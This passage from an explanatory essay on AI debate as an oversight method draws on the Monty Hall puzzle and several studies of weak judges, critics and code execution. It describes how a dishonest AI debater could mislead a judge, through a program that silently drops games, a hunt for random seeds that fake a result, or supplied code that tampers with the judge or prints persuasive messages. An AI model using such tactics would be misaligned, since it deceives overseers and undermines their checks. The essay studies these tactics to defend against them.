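| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the gpt-oss pairing and the one with the smallest judge, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often treated the critic's statement as testimony and summarised it. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the study doesn't show whether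 either would be enough alone.

In one successful debate, the task was to construct a tree, a branching diagram of n points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the question and one trivial case, then approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three points with a total of 3, a case neither debater had worked through. The smallest total for three points is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

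A judge from the gpt-oss pairing did the opposite. The program it was judging printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct answer was 1. The critic named this input but misreported what the program would print. The judge wrote a table of checks that wrongly gave the program a special rule for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Running the program once with an input of 0 would have shown the mistake.

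Some models invented errors in correct programs. One critic skipped a step while tracing a program by hand, got the wrong result, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the missing step. In another debate, the proposer and the critic both said, correctly, that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a supposed bug that the line just above it prevents.

The study has several weaknesses. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account by the same authors, describes most of them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. When the judge in the larger Qwen pairing received a simpler prompt, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. An AI model also assigned the labels behind the last column of the table, and no human checked them.

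Letting the judge run programs should prevent many of these mistakes, provided that it does so. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, tested judges who had to decide whether to trust an answer from a simulation program that an AI model had written. Some judges could run the program as well as read it, but had no instructions on how to test it. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran the program in only 41.8% of its cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 11 of 50, and they decided the rest by reading. Of the answers that the Haiku judge was most confident in, 1.4% were wrong. A method that always ran tests trusted the same number of answers and none of them was wrong. (The Sonnet judge made no mistakes either, but on too few cases to compare.)

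### Two programs and one line

Suppose that in a debate over the door puzzle each side submits a program. Both programs begin in the same way:

1. Put the car behind a random door.
2. Pick a random door for the contestant.
3. Choose one of the other two doors at random for the host.

If the host's door has the car, the honest debater's program has the host choose the other unchosen door instead, while the dishonest debater's program abandons the game and starts a new one. Each program then opens the host's door and records whether switching or staying wins. After a million games, the honest debater's program prints a win rate of about 2/3 for switching, and the dishonest debater's program prints about 1/2.

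Some programmers have written the second version by accident, and a dishonest debater can defend it with true statements. The car starts behind a random door, and in every game the program counts, the host opens a door the contestant didn't choose, shows a goat and offers the switch. Both programs would pass a check that they run, that their two percentages add up to 100, and that the host never shows the car in a counted game.

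Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, explain why such checks are useless for choosing between two programs. Evidence for that choice has to be independent of the answer under review and has to differ between the two candidates. They tested a published system in which several AI agents compared a correct program with one that had a subtle bug, by listing claims about each program and checking them. The system rated the programs equally good in 78% to 95% of comparisons. In about three-quarters of all comparisons, it had asked the same questions about both programs, so the answers couldn't distinguish them.

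By this standard, each program's printed result is poor evidence, since it only repeats the claim of the debater who wrote the program. A better check is to count the games each program starts. To record a million games, the honest program starts a million and the dishonest one starts about 1.5 million. The half-million that the dishonest program doesn't record are all games in which the contestant first picked a goat, so switching would have won them under the standard rules. The judge can now see that the debate is only about one line of code and what a host should do when the door he is about to open has the car.

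Running the programs again would not show which one is right, because each would keep printing its own number however many games it played. The judge has to compare the programs with the question. If the question states the standard rules, the host always opens a door with a goat, so a program never has a reason to abandon a game, and the dishonest debater's line of code that does so is wrong. The judge can see this without calculating any probabilities, so the decision is easier than the one the professors faced.

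The question as Parade printed it doesn't fully state the host's rule, so a careful judge would answer that the result depends on that rule. Bowman's plan allows for this by letting the judge leave a debate unresolved.

Ambiguous questions are common even in the sets of programming problems that researchers use to test AI models. Elasky and colleagues reviewed one set, BigCodeBench, mostly with AI reviewers, and flagged 646 of its 1,140 tasks as having at least one fault in the question or the tests. One task asked for a series with as many values as there were days in a date range, counting both the first and last dates. For 1 to 10 January, two debaters wrote programs that returned ten values, and the judge approved them, but the tests required nine and rejected both programs.

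In earlier debates about BigCodeBench tasks, the judge approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. The researchers traced the difference to faulty tests and unclear questions, so when a judge and a test disagree, the test may be wrong.

Formal proof has the same limitation. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model translates a user's request into a precise specification, and a solver, a program that checks logical statements, then proves whether an AI system's work meets it. Its developers say that separating the two steps makes oversight immune to persuasion. A debater can't persuade the solver, but could still influence the translation. If the model translates "the host opens No. 3 and shows a goat" as a rule for a host who doesn't know where the car is, the solver will validly prove that the chance of winning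 by switching is 1/2.

### What the judge should insist on

The judge should have the debaters agree on the rules before anyone runs a program. The rules should cover every case, including what the host does when both unchosen doors hide goats and when one hides the car. A debater who wants a host who doesn't know where the car is would then have to propose that openly, and the judge could compare the proposal with the question. Once the results are in, each side has a reason to prefer the rules that support its answer.

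The judge should also write the program, or have a system with no stake in the debate write it from the agreed rules. The two independent programs at Los Alamos were unlikely to share a programming mistake. An AI judge similar to the debaters is less protected against shared mistakes, because it may misread the rules in the same way they do.

Any program then needs a test whose answer both sides accept in advance. A good test for the dishonest program above is to check how often the contestant's first pick is the car. Both debaters should accept that a random pick from three doors is right a third of the time. In the games that the dishonest program counts, the first pick is right half the time. If the dishonest debater objects to the test only after seeing this result, the judge has good reason to be suspicious.

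A program can also score switching without simulating the host. It prints the right answer, 2/3, for the standard rules, but it would print 2/3 for any other rule too. The judge can catch this by changing the host's rule to one with an obvious result. If the host offers a switch only to contestants who have picked the car, switching must lose every time, so a program that still prints 2/3 does not simulate the host.

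Abdul-Muumin and colleagues found the same fault in programs that simulate business processes. In one loan office's records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. An AI-written program ignored the recorded times and assumed one day for everybody. It reproduced the office's history perfectly, so it passed the usual check. When someone asked what would have happened if an applicant had finished in one second, its answer was a day late. To catch such faults, the team changed the same kind of input for another applicant and checked whether the output changed. Programs written by Claude models gave 277 wrong answers in all. Checking the programs against history left 207 of these in place, and adding tests aimed at the requested change left 5. The tests needed only about 1.5 runs of the program per question, but they also rejected some correct answers.

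A debater who supplies the random numbers could cheat without changing the code. Most programs generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same games. Under the standard rules, a contestant who switches in 200 games wins 100 or fewer only about once in 1.2 million attempts. That result would be convincing evidence for even odds if the seed were chosen at random, but a debater could try seeds until one produced it. The search would take about 240 million games, or roughly four minutes at the speed of the Los Alamos program in 1991. The judge should therefore choose the seed and the number of games after the debaters have submitted their programs. With a million games, finding a seed that gives a misleading result would be impossible in practice.

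Finally, the judge should isolate any code a debater supplies. The slides about the hash function simply state that the code is safe to run, but a dishonest debater's program could try to alter the judge's program or print a message meant to influence the judge. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues ran every AI-written program in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network connection and no access to files beyond its own folder and the system's standard libraries. In a debate, the judge could also accept only the numbers it requested from the sandbox.

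### Which claims a trial can settle

The school trials of 1991 had four advantages. Vos Savant's instructions fixed the host's rule, at least as far as it affects the average. Three cups, a penny and a die cost almost nothing. People who doubted her could run the trial themselves, and many did. And the trials measured how often switching wins, which her critics had got wrong.

Few questions people might put to an AI debate have all four. The table sorts some of the claims discussed so far.

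| Disputed claim | Do both sides agree on the rules? | Can a doubter afford to run it? | Does the result answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching wins 2/3 of games under the standard rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The contestant in Parade's question should switch | No, the host's rule is incomplete | Yes | Only for the rule that the judge assumes |
| A system can reverse Bitcoin's hash function | Yes | Yes, if the system hands over its code | Yes |
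| A program has no errors | Usually | Yes | Only if a test finds an error |
| The water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble melts | Yes | Yes, with real ice | Yes |
| A claim about COVID-19 is true | Often not | Rarely | Sometimes |
| A research plan is sound | No | Rarely | Rarely |

One failed trial proves that a program has an error, as the input of 0 would have done, but a thousand successful trials don't prove that it has none. A debater who says the program is faulty can therefore win by naming one input that makes it fail, while a debater who says it is correct has to hope that the successful trials convince the judge.

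A computer simulation can settle the door puzzle, but it can't settle whether a melting ice cube raises the water level in a glass, though that question also has a definite answer. The door game consists entirely of its rules, so a program that follows them is playing the real game. A program about melting ice would need a rule for how high the ice floats and how much water it leaves, which is what the debaters disagree about. The judge would do better to put a real ice cube in a glass of water, mark the water level and check it again after the ice melts.

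Testing most claims about COVID-19 takes a study with many participants that lasts months. The judge can't run one during a debate and has to trust the people who did. Some of the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were sceptical of this kind of evidence. The teachers who doubted the Monty Hall answer in 1991 had an easier time, because they only had to trust themselves and their pupils.

Even when a claim is well suited to simulation, the judge may accept the result only reluctantly, as Erdős did, or not at all. An AI judge that has learned one answer well could blame a contrary result on a bug in its own program.

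### Does a judge with a computer need the debate?

One objection to AI debate is that a judge who can run a trial doesn't need to hear an argument. This is true of the door puzzle under the standard rules, because a judge who can turn the four rules into a short program will get the answer faster than by listening to the debate.

Debate also helped less with a stronger judge in a study by Elasky and colleagues. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced a smaller model as the judge of programming debates between copies of itself, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Results with debate were about the same, but the stronger judge did much better without a critic. Being able to run programs makes a judge stronger, so debate probably helps such a judge less.

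More elaborate procedures can also reduce accuracy. In Aly and colleagues' experiment, the system of several agents chose the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons overall, while the single model it was built from was right in 73.4% when asked directly. When the system declined to answer wherever it had asked identical questions about both programs, its accuracy on the rest rose to 36.9%, still about half the single model's.

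But the objection assumes that the judge knows which trial to run. In the tree problem, the judge working alone tested the program only on the examples in the question and one trivial case, and it needed the critic to tell it where to look. Debate can also show that a question is unclear, since two capable debaters with sound arguments for different answers may be reading it differently. Elasky and colleagues used debate transcripts this way to find faults in BigCodeBench.

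Some programs also take too long for the judge to run or follow. For these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate about the run. Suppose the judge has approved a program for the door game and a list of random numbers, but can check only one game by hand. One debater states how many of a million games switching won, and the other disputes the total. They repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of games, as in the example with the primes, until one game remains. The judge then plays that game with the listed numbers and three cups.

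Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that in a debate of this kind the honest side needs only somewhat more computation than running the program, and has the advantage even over an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method establishes what a program prints, but the judge must still decide whether it is the right program. The slides list, among the unsolved problems, questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

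Even where a judge does need help, a full debate may be unnecessary. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. They suggest that one answer, one independent critique and a judge who checks the critique may be enough, with less computation, although they did not test whether the later rounds would help in training.

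Elasky and colleagues are interested in the long term in work that nobody can check by running a program, such as research proposals and experimental plans. They hope a critic could break such work down into smaller claims that a judge can check, for example that an experiment has overlooked another possible cause of its result. They chose programming tasks and grid puzzles because these have known answers, and they have not yet tested the method on problems without known answers.
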